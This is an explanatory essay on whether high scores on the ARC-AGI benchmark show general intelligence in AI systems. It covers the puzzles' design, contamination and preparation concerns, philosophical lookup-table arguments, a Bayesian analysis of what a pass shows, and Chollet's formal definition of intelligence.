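# Does success on ARC-AGI show general intelligence?

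## What is ARC-AGI, and what was it built to measure?

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, presented the first version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, now maintains the series and runs yearly contests on it. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles with coloured grids, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small games without instructions.

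AI models now score near the top of both puzzle versions, and people disagree about what that shows, as they do about results on the games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the lead on the games in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited better logical reasoning, while Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games, thought the model's results on that set were consistent with training on the genre. In September, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributed a near-perfect result by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the software around the model.

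### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle consists of some pairs of grids (usually about three, sometimes as many as six) and one unpaired input grid. A grid has at most 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours, as the technology company Cognizant explains in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). The same hidden rule turns each pair's input grid into its output grid. The test-taker works out the rule from the pairs and applies it to the unpaired grid.

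The test-taker builds the output grid from scratch, choosing its size and filling in every cell. An answer with even one wrong cell is marked wrong, though scorers commonly allow two tries. A language model usually receives the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour, and writes its answer in the same form.

In an invented example, the first input is a black six-by-six grid with three red squares and one blue square. Every square measures two cells by two, and no square touches another. The output is a single row of three red cells. The second input has two green squares and a yellow one, and its output is a row of two green cells. The third input has four blue squares and two red ones, and its output is a row of four blue cells. The test grid is twelve by twelve and has five yellow squares and three green ones.

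The rule is to find the colour with the most squares and draw one cell of that colour for each of them. The first pair alone might suggest counting the red squares, but the second pair has no red, and the third has red but its output is blue. The answer is therefore a row of five yellow cells. Six yellow cells would score nothing, and so would five in a column or the row of twenty that a solver would draw by counting cells instead of squares.

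People see at once that four touching cells of one colour form a single object, even though the example pairs don't indicate this. The benchmark's design relies heavily on this kind of knowledge.

### What Chollet wanted to test

Chollet objected to comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games, because enough training data or built-in knowledge can raise a system's score without making it any better at new problems. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its existing knowledge and experience to learn new skills. He wanted a test of that ability that would be fair to both people and machines.

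The foundation bases its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the same idea. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans", and the foundation rejects the popular definition, a system that can automate most economically valuable work. It also calls ARC-AGI, which it makes itself, the only AI benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. That is a large claim for one family of tests. Chollet made a narrower one in 2019, that the puzzles could measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence. Psychologists use "fluid" for the ability to reason about new problems, as distinct from the knowledge and skills a person already has.

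Several features of the puzzles follow from the aim. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver who has memorised one rule gains little on the next. The scored puzzles must be new to both the system and its developers, who could otherwise solve them and write the solutions into the program. No puzzle should require knowledge that people learn at school or from a particular culture. ARC Prize points out that a test with English words would disadvantage people who know no English and any system that hasn't been trained on a vast amount of text.

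That leaves Core Knowledge, a term the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others use for basic assumptions that people have at birth or acquire very early, with hardly any teaching. The puzzles draw on four groups of these assumptions.

- Objects: neighbouring cells can form one thing, a thing goes on existing when something else covers it, and things affect each other by contact.
- Agents and goals: some things move as if they were trying to get somewhere, and they take a sensible route.
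- Number: small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
- Space: shapes have symmetry and can be turned, mirrored or enlarged, and one shape can lie inside another or connect to it.

To solve the invented puzzle above, a solver needs the first group to see squares in a grid of cells, and the third to count them. Chollet aimed for puzzles that require knowledge as close as possible to what humans have innately. How close he came is an empirical question, and some puzzles may come closer than others.

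### Who gets to see which puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 comes in several sets so that some puzzles can be kept from developers and stay new to them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* describes these sets. Anyone can download 400 training puzzles, meant for practice, and 400 public evaluation puzzles, meant for checking a finished system. Both sets have been online for years, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the solver encountered anything new.

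Two smaller sets of 100 puzzles each are better protected. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set, which it picked by hand in mid-2024, to test closed models, which run only on their owners' servers. This requires sending the puzzles to those servers, where the owners could in principle record them. The private set is kept within the contest. Entrants submit programs that run without an internet connection on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Scores on the private set decided the contests of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

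Only systems that an entrant can package and submit within the contest's computing limits are tested on the best-protected puzzles. Most claims of general intelligence are about large commercial models, which are never tested on these puzzles.

### What the later versions changed

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format, and ARC Prize describes it as resistant to brute force. A brute-force program tries combinations of simple grid operations (rotate, recolour, crop, count) until one reproduces the example pairs, which works fairly well when the rule is short. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles more often combine several rules, make one rule depend on the context, or give a symbol a meaning that holds only within that puzzle, and each extra step multiplies the combinations a program must try. The designers also tested the puzzles on people, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every puzzle is solvable without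 prior training.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids-to-grids format with 135 turn-based game environments, where the player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. Its percentages therefore can't be compared directly with those of the earlier versions.

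All three versions of ARC-AGI follow ARC Prize's principle of "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". The foundation looks for tasks that ordinary people can do but current AI systems fail. A low score at launch therefore partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks and isn't a neutral measure of what AI can do.

### How developers make a current model

Most of the argument about ARC-AGI concerns how a model was trained before the test. The commercial models with the highest scores are large language models, which are neural networks with billions or more of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train these models in stages.

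In the first stage, pretraining, developers give the network an enormous amount of text and code, often with images, and have it predict each fragment of text from what came before. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns grammar, facts, programming and many other patterns. Much of the material comes from the public web, where people have posted ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles, programs that solve them and long discussions of how to solve them. Outsiders can rarely establish whether a given model's training data include these pages.

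Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, using problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program checks them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the kind of working that led to right answers more likely. Grid puzzles suit this method very well because a computer can easily compare two grids cell by cell, and developers can write software that generates thousands of new puzzles. A model can therefore practise this kind of puzzle extensively without seeing any from the test.

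The last part happens during the test. The parameters are normally fixed by then, but the model can write out a long chain of working before it answers. On a grid puzzle, it may propose a rule, try it on the example pairs, find that it fails on the second pair and start again. Developers can also run many such chains in parallel and choose among the answers. ARC Prize (2025) says its benchmark pinpointed the arrival of these "AI reasoning systems" in 2024. The extra computing can be expensive. A run of OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 a puzzle, though a year later the company's GPT-5.2 cost about $12, largely because it ran fewer chains in parallel. Some contest entrants also keep training their model on the example pairs of the puzzle it is trying to solve. Researchers call all these techniques test-time adaptation.

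The two or three example pairs in a test puzzle are a tiny part of the information a model can use to solve it. A person also brings long experience to the puzzle, but that experience seldom includes thousands of grid puzzles with the answers given.

### The scores so far

ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for five years. In December 2024, OpenAI presented results for o3-preview, an experimental model different from the o3 it later released to the public. ARC Prize called this the first effective solution and a step-change in AI systems' ability to generalize.

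AI systems reached high scores on ARC-AGI-2 faster. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the first contest on it, which opened in March 2025, drew 1,455 teams, and that the best of them solved under a quarter of the private puzzles, at a computing cost of $0.20 a puzzle. About sixteen months after that contest opened, Claude Opus 5 scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's own testing. For the 2026 contest, the last on this version, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private set within Kaggle's limits on computing. Four teams beat the target, according to results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, competed under the name Fields Model. The team's press release, published by FinanzNachrichten as *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, says the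 system used open-source AI.

| Date | System | Test and set | Score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, less computing | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75% | ARC Prize |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, more computing | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 87% | ARC Prize |
| November 2025 | Winning contest entry | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24% | ARC Prize contest (*ARC Prize 2025*) |
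| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 97.5% | ARC Prize, as reported by The Decoder |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 90.4% | ARC Prize, as reported by The Decoder |
| December 2026 | Fields Model | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | ARC Prize contest, as reported by Faisal |

The two latest ARC-AGI-2 scores are less than a point apart, but they are different achievements. Chen's system worked offline on puzzles that no outside party had seen, so leaked answers are a much smaller worry. But its makers entered it in a contest on this kind of puzzle, whereas Anthropic sells Claude Opus 5 for all sorts of work. A score would be better evidence of general intelligence if a general-purpose system had earned it on puzzles no outside party had seen, and neither score in the table meets both conditions.

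Scores that developers measure themselves deserve more caution. Cognizant reports about 76% on ARC-AGI-1 for a small model it trained from scratch on ARC data, but the company ran the test itself, on the public evaluation set. The figure may well be accurate, but it offers less assurance than a score on puzzles the foundation controls.

With scores on ARC-AGI-2 close to their ceiling, the foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that its tasks will require a system to come up with new ideas, whereas the existing versions can reward skilful use of known ones.

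## Why might solving a benchmark fail to show general intelligence?

When a person solves a set of grid puzzles they have never seen before, it is reasonable to conclude that they are good at reasoning about new problems. The argument against concluding the same about a machine with the same score has five steps.

1. People who solve such puzzles do so by a general ability to reason about new problems, since they haven't prepared for these ones.
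2. A high score is therefore good evidence that a person has this ability.
3. A machine may reach the same answers another way, for instance by a method that its developers built or trained for this kind of puzzle.
4. The score counts the right answers and contains no information about how the solver found them.
5. So a high score need not be good evidence that a machine has general ability, even though it is good evidence for a person.

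The conclusion is fairly weak. A machine with a high score may well have general ability, but establishing that requires knowing more about the machine. Most of the disagreement is about the third step, particularly how likely a machine is to get a high score without general ability.

### What chess taught

Chess is the usual precedent for solving a benchmark without general intelligence. *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973) lists abilities that people use in chess, such as reasoning, search, planning, complex perception and memory, and several kinds of learning, including study from books. Chollet writes that many people in the 1970s thought chess required the entire scope of rational thought. If they were right, anyone who built a champion chess program would have had to build those abilities first.

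In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs of its kind search through possible moves and replies, score the resulting positions, and choose the move that leaves the opponent's best reply least damaging. According to Chollet, researchers found that they had learned how to build a chess machine but very little about human thought. Neither the machine nor the knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games. The Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod had hoped in the 1960s that chess would do for AI what the fruit fly did for genetics. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought Kronrod was right to hope for this but complained in the abstract of a talk that computer chess had become "more of a sport than a vehicle for science".

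Chollet argues that someone with general abilities can learn chess and many other things, but that skill at chess doesn't by itself show general abilities, because chess can also be solved without them. Inferring general abilities from chess skill is safe for people because nobody is born knowing chess. A strong player must have learned it, using abilities that would also work for other subjects.

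Newell claimed less for chess in his essay than this history suggests. He complained that psychologists ran too many small, unconnected experiments, and he proposed chess as one complex task that they could study thoroughly, so that their results would have to fit together. He was recommending a way to study people, and did not claim in the essay that a winning program would be intelligent. He also granted that chess leaves out many important mental activities, because "no task is universal".

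Chollet argues for a stronger principle. If intelligence consists in acquiring skills, then skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. He designed ARC-AGI to come close to meeting this condition by giving each puzzle its own rule.

Whether success on ARC-AGI comes close to showing general intelligence depends on how broad its range of problems is. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the puzzles are all one very specific type of problem. The solver always has to find a rule that turns one grid into another by combining a small number of basic operations, and can check a candidate rule on the example pairs before answering. It never has to work out how to represent the problem, which is often the harder part of other problems. If they are right, ARC-AGI is closer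 to a narrow test like chess than Chollet intended.

### Answers from a table

Deep Blue owed its skill to built-in knowledge. To show how training data can do the same job, Chollet describes a lookup table.

Suppose a developer wants a program to play a video game. She fills a table with situations from the game and a good move for each. When the program meets a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and makes the move stored there. It plays badly with a small table, but about as well as whoever supplied the moves once every possible situation is close to a stored one. The method works for any task with unlimited examples. The program can handle situations that aren't in the table, but only if its measure of similarity places them near a stored one, and more data doesn't improve that measure.

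In 2019 Chollet thought the neural networks of the day were conceptually similar to such a table. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play and beaten top players. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. The comparison is harder to defend for recent models, which can propose a rule for a puzzle, test it and replace it. Chollet also allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalize better.

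In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. One reading of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, rests on this idea.

Block imagines a very large team of programmers who write down every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party always responds sensibly. The list is finite because only finitely many strings of letters can be typed in an hour. A machine then uses the list to converse with a judge. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. It would reply sensibly for the whole hour, yet Block says that it has "the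 intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of anything clever it says, such as a pun.

Block does not think the same is true of every machine, even though people design them all. He argues that if designers give a machine general means of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own however much their parents did to develop it. He also does not require a machine to work as people do. He would count Martians with very different mental machinery as intelligent, and he rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up replies that someone else has stored.

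The table would also be enormous. Block considers rough figures of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 such sentences in an hour's conversation, which would give 10^1500 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. His main reply to this objection is that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

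This reply works against a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't carry over so easily to benchmarks. People who are impressed by an ARC-AGI score usually treat it as evidence of intelligence, not as a definition of it, and a machine that nobody could build can't be an alternative explanation for a real score. A complete table of answers for ARC-AGI would be as impossible to build as Block's, since a single grid of the largest size can be filled in 10^900 ways. A system that solves puzzles it hasn't seen must therefore be using something more compact than a list of answers. The realistic worry is that it uses a stock of puzzle-solving methods that work only on coloured grids.

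Block discusses a similar objection, based on a remark by Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon that an intelligent system has to keep the number of possibilities it searches from multiplying with every step of a task. One could then define intelligence as responding sensibly without such growth. Block answers that this definition concedes his point because it includes a condition on how the machine works inside. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects his argument on the grounds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, better tests of behaviour might be enough to expose such machines.

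Passing a short test of conversation doesn't show general intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They took the model for the human 73% of the time, yet leading models in that period still made mistakes that few people would, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry".

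### Success and its causes

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, applies Block's point to benchmarks. He argues that even if a generally intelligent system would pass a test, a system that passes it isn't necessarily generally intelligent. Inferring that it is would be a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Roitblat compares this to finding that the cookies are gone, which isn't enough to work out who took them. His example from AI is Winogrande, a test in which a model has to work out what an ambiguous word refers to. Ten models had scored above 85% on it, but the score alone doesn't show what method a model used.

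He also describes how a model might pass ARC-AGI without reasoning. A developer generates all the grid patterns that fit the benchmark's constraints and hires people to pick out the ones that make sense in terms of objects, numbers and so on. The same people write down which transformations each pattern could illustrate, a program applies the transformations, and the people check the results. The model then only has to report what these people decided, so they have done both the abstraction and the reasoning. As with Block's table, the full set of patterns would be too large, but a developer could do something similar with a large sample.

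Right answers on a benchmark can be evidence of general intelligence, so Roitblat goes too far in concluding that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring it. A doctor who infers measles from a rash also reasons from effect to cause, and it would be odd to call the rash worthless as evidence. How strong the evidence is depends on how often people have such a rash without having measles.

### How much a pass should count

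Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let G stand for "the system is general", N for "the system is narrow", and P for probability. Then:

P(G given a pass) = P(pass given G) × P(G) ÷ [P(pass given G) × P(G) + P(pass given N) × P(N)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the test a system has a 10% chance of being general, and that general systems pass 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are general and 95 of those pass. The other 900 are narrow.

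If developers have prepared the narrow systems specifically for this kind of puzzle, perhaps 60% of the 900 pass, which is 540. With the 95 general systems that pass, the total is 635, so a pass raises the probability that a system is general from 10% to about 15%. If nobody has prepared the narrow systems, perhaps only 2% of them pass, which is 18. Then 95 of the 113 systems that pass are general, and the probability is about 84%.

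An outsider often won't know which case applies. The middle row of the table is based on a 50% chance that a narrow system has had the preparation.

| Narrow systems | Share of them that pass | Probability of generality after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Even chance of preparation | 31% | 25% | 0.8% |
| Unprepared | 2% | 84% | 0.6% |

Only the narrow systems' chance of passing differs between rows; the puzzles and the general systems' performance stay the same. This is why keeping the test puzzles secret isn't enough on its own. Secrecy prevents a developer from storing the answers, but it doesn't prevent practice on similar puzzles. We would need evidence, not just a thought experiment, to know what developers did and how well narrow methods perform.

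In all three rows, a failure counts heavily against generality, even though preparation makes a pass much weaker evidence for it. This assumes that general systems pass 95% of the time, which might not be true. An intelligent system could fail because it received the puzzle in an unsuitable form or ran out of time, and if that happens often, a low score is weaker evidence against generality.

The starting probability matters too. If it is 1% instead of 10%, a pass by a system known not to have been prepared raises the probability that the system is general to only about 32%. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a test and still draw different conclusions from the result, because one thought general AI much less likely beforehand. The example also simplifies by treating systems as either general or not, whereas Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree that depends on how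 wide a range of tasks a system can learn and how efficiently it learns them.

### Are the critics moving the goalposts?

Some people regard all of this as an excuse. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. This is called the "AI effect". Chollet quotes a similar complaint from Reed: "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright." In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott described the same reaction to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov. A year before the match, he had told his students that computers wouldn't challenge the best players for many years. After he and others turned out to be wrong, many people hurried to explain that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent after all.

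Besides chess, Pfister and Jud list Go, image recognition, translation and writing meaningful text as tasks that people thought would require intelligence until machines could do them. The complaint is still current. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says that the target has continually moved.

Chollet replies that the complaint confuses a process with its product. Engineers used their intelligence to write the chess program, and the program records the result. He argues that it is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

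Block answers the related charge that critics are giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He imagines a man called Jones who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays Black in one game and White in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board, a trick he read about in a comic book. Anyone who learns this stops thinking Jones's play shows he is intelligent. They haven't changed what they mean by "intelligent", because the ordinary meaning already allows that a performance can depend on someone else's intelligence.

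These are fair answers for Deep Blue, and Newell's remark that no task is universal appeared 24 years before the match. But a critic can give the same answers to any result. They carry weight when the critic can describe the narrow method, as anyone can for a chess program, or has said in advance what result would count as a success. Nobody can simply read the method off a large neural network, so a critic who claims it used a shortcut should have evidence, such as a sharp drop in the score when the puzzles are slightly altered.

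ARC-AGI's makers can themselves be accused of moving the goalposts, since they release a harder version each time AI systems catch up. Pfister and Jud quote Chollet's reaction to the o3 result in 2024, which he called "a genuine breakthrough" while also writing that ARC-AGI "is not an acid test for AGI". The two statements are compatible, because a result can make general intelligence much more likely but still far from certain. But they are easier to accept from someone who said beforehand how much a pass would prove.

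*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, makes the accusation in the opposite direction, arguing that recent announcements of AGI depend on redefining it. In a summary reproduced in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro says the announcements replace the original standard of robustness, generalization and reliability with agreement with benchmarks. He adds that the same behaviour can come from "totally different epistemic pipelines".

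### Could enough special cases amount to generality?

Another reply is that it doesn't matter if a machine uses narrow methods. If a system had a good method for chess, another for translation, another for grid puzzles, and so on for everything people do, it is hard to see what general intelligence would add.

Some views of the human mind support this. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought of the mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs. Chollet thinks that picture is probably wrong, but he agrees that human intelligence is general only within limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They are also nearly unable to reason about shapes in four dimensions. If human ability has limits like these, a large enough collection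 of skills might match it.

Pfister and Jud define a skill as the ability to achieve a particular goal under known conditions, and intelligence as the ability to create new skills when the conditions are unknown. As long as all the conditions are known, stored skills can replace intelligence completely. But nobody can store a skill for circumstances that nobody foresaw, and these arise all the time in everyday life. For the same reason, Chollet doesn't think that adding tasks to a benchmark makes it a test of generality if developers know all the tasks beforehand. Roitblat adds that the number of problems a system can solve is a poor measure, since a pocket calculator can solve an almost unlimited number.

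It also matters whether the model or its developer fills the gaps in what the model can do. Suppose a company collects the tasks its model fails, trains the next model on them, and repeats this every few months. The product might become steadily more useful without any model being better than the last at handling something new. The ability to deal with novelty would belong to the company's staff. Customers with familiar tasks might never notice this limitation, but anyone who relied on the model in an unusual situation could.

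A better version of the reply is that training on a great many special cases may itself produce general ability. A network with limited capacity can't store a separate solution for everything, so it may have to learn methods that many tasks share, and some of those methods could work on tasks outside its training. Neither Chollet nor Block rules this out. Chollet says that a learning machine may be intelligent, but that exposure to data doesn't guarantee it. On this view, we can find out by giving the system tasks unlike the ones it trained on, and the disagreement about ARC-AGI becomes a disagreement about how much its tasks differ from those in training.

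### What "general intelligence" would have to mean

So far "general" has had a loose meaning, and people who argue about AGI often mean different things by it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological testing or learning did not, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The evidence is now dated and one person did the scoring, but the exercise shows how much a verdict can depend on the definition. A pass on ARC-AGI can be checked in the same way against three of the main definitions.

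The first definition is learning efficiency, which Chollet and ARC Prize use. Solving ARC-AGI is directly relevant to this definition because every puzzle has a new rule to learn, but it doesn't entail general intelligence. Efficiency is how well a system performs relative to the knowledge it started with and the examples it was shown, while the score measures only performance. Two systems with the same score can differ greatly in efficiency if only one of them has practised on a million similar puzzles. The definition also requires a wide range of tasks, and coloured-grid puzzles are a small part of that range.

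The second is economically valuable work. OpenAI's charter, which Scientific American quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most work of this kind. Most jobs involve things that the puzzles leave out, such as keeping track of a project for months, dealing with colleagues and noticing that the instructions were wrong, so passing ARC-AGI doesn't entail AGI in this sense either. A system could also fail ARC-AGI and still meet this definition, since it could in principle do most paid work from acquired knowledge and be poor at novel puzzles. Whether models with high ARC-AGI scores also tend to be better at useful work is a separate, empirical question.

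The third is breadth across human abilities. Aguilera Briones describes a proposal by 33 authors that defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. It relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. The 33 authors tested AI models and found them strong on tasks that draw on knowledge but severely deficient in storing long-term memories. ARC-AGI's grid puzzles mainly test reasoning and, depending on how a model receives them, some visual processing, so a system could solve them even if it couldn't remember anything from one day to the next.

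People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations *g*. They found it by testing people, who have broadly similar brains and had not trained for the tests on millions of examples. Developers can train a machine heavily for one ability and hardly at all for another, so researchers would have to show that test scores are also correlated in machines before they could use a reasoning score to infer other abilities.

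## How can prior knowledge and training data be counted?

In his 2019 paper, Chollet expressed his definition of intelligence as a formula that accounts for how much preparation a system needed. It defines intelligence as the rate at which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at valuable tasks that involve something new. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar amounts of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

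Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real model, but it still helps clarify the disagreement between someone who says a model learned a rule from three examples and someone who says it was already trained on most of the internet.

### Measuring knowledge by the length of programs

The formula needs a common unit for knowledge, practice and novelty. Chollet uses algorithmic complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a string s of 0s and 1s, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string on a fixed type of computer. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a much shorter program.

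Programs are strings too, so they have a complexity. The relative complexity H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b as input. Let a be a program that mirrors a grid and then turns the red cells blue. If b is a program that mirrors grids, H(a | b) is small, because only the recolouring is missing. If b is a chess program, it hardly helps, so H(a | b) is almost as large as H(a).

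Chollet also treats intelligence as a property of the learning system and skill as a property of the "skill program" that the system produces. On a grid puzzle, the system uses the example pairs to write a program for the rule, and this program then turns the test grid into an answer.

### The terms of the formula

Let Sol be the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard, and let Start be the learning system before it has seen anything of the task. Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the system already contains. (P stood for probability in the previous section, but here it stands for priors.)

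P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | Start)] ÷ H(Sol)

Experience, E, is the relevant information the system receives during training. It is the sum, over all training steps, of how much the new data at each step shorten the missing part of the solution.

E = sum over steps of [H(Sol | System) − H(Sol | System, Data)] ÷ H(Sol)

"System" means the system as it is at that step. Data it has already absorbed add nothing, but data it failed to absorb count again when they are repeated. In Chollet's example, a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a course, while a slow learner needs 90 more, so experience covers ten steps for the fast learner and all 100 for the slow one.

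The third term is generalization difficulty, GD. Let Fit be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations.

GD = H(Sol | Fit, Start) ÷ H(Sol)

This difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the starting system and the shortest program that fits the training data. Chollet describes it as the share "explained" by that program, but his formula gives the share left unexplained. The formula must be what he meant, because he assigns a difficulty of zero to tasks where the shortest training program already passes the test.

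The shortest program that fits the training data can fail on new data. Chollet gives the example of points on a line, where the point at −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, which is at −0.1 and is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the new point right, because it keeps information that seemed useless during training.

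The whole formula is then:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected GD ÷ (P + E)]

Value is how much the person measuring cares about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. "Expected" means averaged over the courses of training the system might go through. A course that leaves the system below the required level adds nothing, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower result.

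### Two systems that both solve the task

Suppose a task has a solution that is 100 bits long. System A starts with 10 relevant bits, learns 30 from the examples and has to supply the other 60. System B starts with 80, learns 10 and has to supply the other 10. Both solve the task, and its value and required skill are the same for both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant bits at the start | 10 | 80 |
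| Relevant bits from the examples | 30 | 10 |
| Bits still to supply | 60 | 10 |
| GD ÷ (P + E) | 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11 |

A benchmark that counts right answers would put A and B level. The formula puts A ahead by a factor of more than 13.

The example simplifies by making the three amounts add up to 100, which leaves unexplained where A gets the last 60 bits. In Chollet's definitions, they can come from the training data, because Fit may leave out information that the data contained, as the above-zero rule did. If the examples contained all 90 bits that A lacked at the start, but Fit kept only 30 of them, then P + E is 1 and A's ratio is 0.6. Treating B in the same way gives 0.1, so A is still well ahead, but now by a factor of six.

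The formula doesn't include computation. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates the definition as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the knowledge and experience needed, but Chollet's version doesn't measure speed. He mentions efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions. Without them, the thousands of dollars spent running o3 on a puzzle don't affect its result, and a system that tries a billion rules counts as just as intelligent as one that finds the right rule immediately, if both used the same information.

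### Only relevant information counts

Chollet counts prior knowledge and training data by how much closer they bring a system to the solution, so irrelevant information adds almost nothing to either count. He says his measure hardly penalises a large system for knowledge unrelated to the task, or a learner for going through noisy data.

The size of a training set therefore proves nothing by itself. A model trained on ten million novels may have learned very little that shortens the solution to a puzzle about mirrored shapes, while a much smaller model trained on 100,000 grid puzzles with answers may have learned nearly everything that would shorten it. Someone who wants to discount a high score has to show that the training data were relevant, not just that they contained trillions of words.

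It also isn't enough for a developer to show that the exact test puzzle was missing from the training data. System B never saw the solution to its task, but it still started with 80% of that solution.

### Where does a system begin?

The formula requires a starting point, and a language model has at least two candidates. If the system is the untrained network together with its training algorithm, pretraining is experience. If the system is the trained model that a customer uses, pretraining is part of its priors. Chollet's examples fit both readings. He counts a training algorithm for games as an intelligent system, and the finished network, which plays one game, as its skill program. But he also counts any engine that can take an ARC puzzle and output a program for it as an intelligent system. A large language model may be able to do this, even though it is a finished network.

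In the toy case, whether the 80 bits count as priors or experience doesn't affect the result, because the formula adds P and E. The choice can matter for slow learners. If B had to see its 80 bits three times in pretraining to learn them, they would count as 240 bits of experience, giving B a ratio of 0.04, but only 80 bits of priors, giving it a ratio of 0.11.

Leaving pretraining out altogether is a much bigger mistake. Someone who looks only at the examples in the puzzle will think that B started from nothing, learned 10 bits and supplied 90, which gives a ratio of 9. The same mistake with A gives about 2.3. B, which brought most of the solution with it, then looks nearly four times as intelligent as A. Anyone who is impressed that a model worked out a rule from three examples, without asking what it already knew, is making this mistake.

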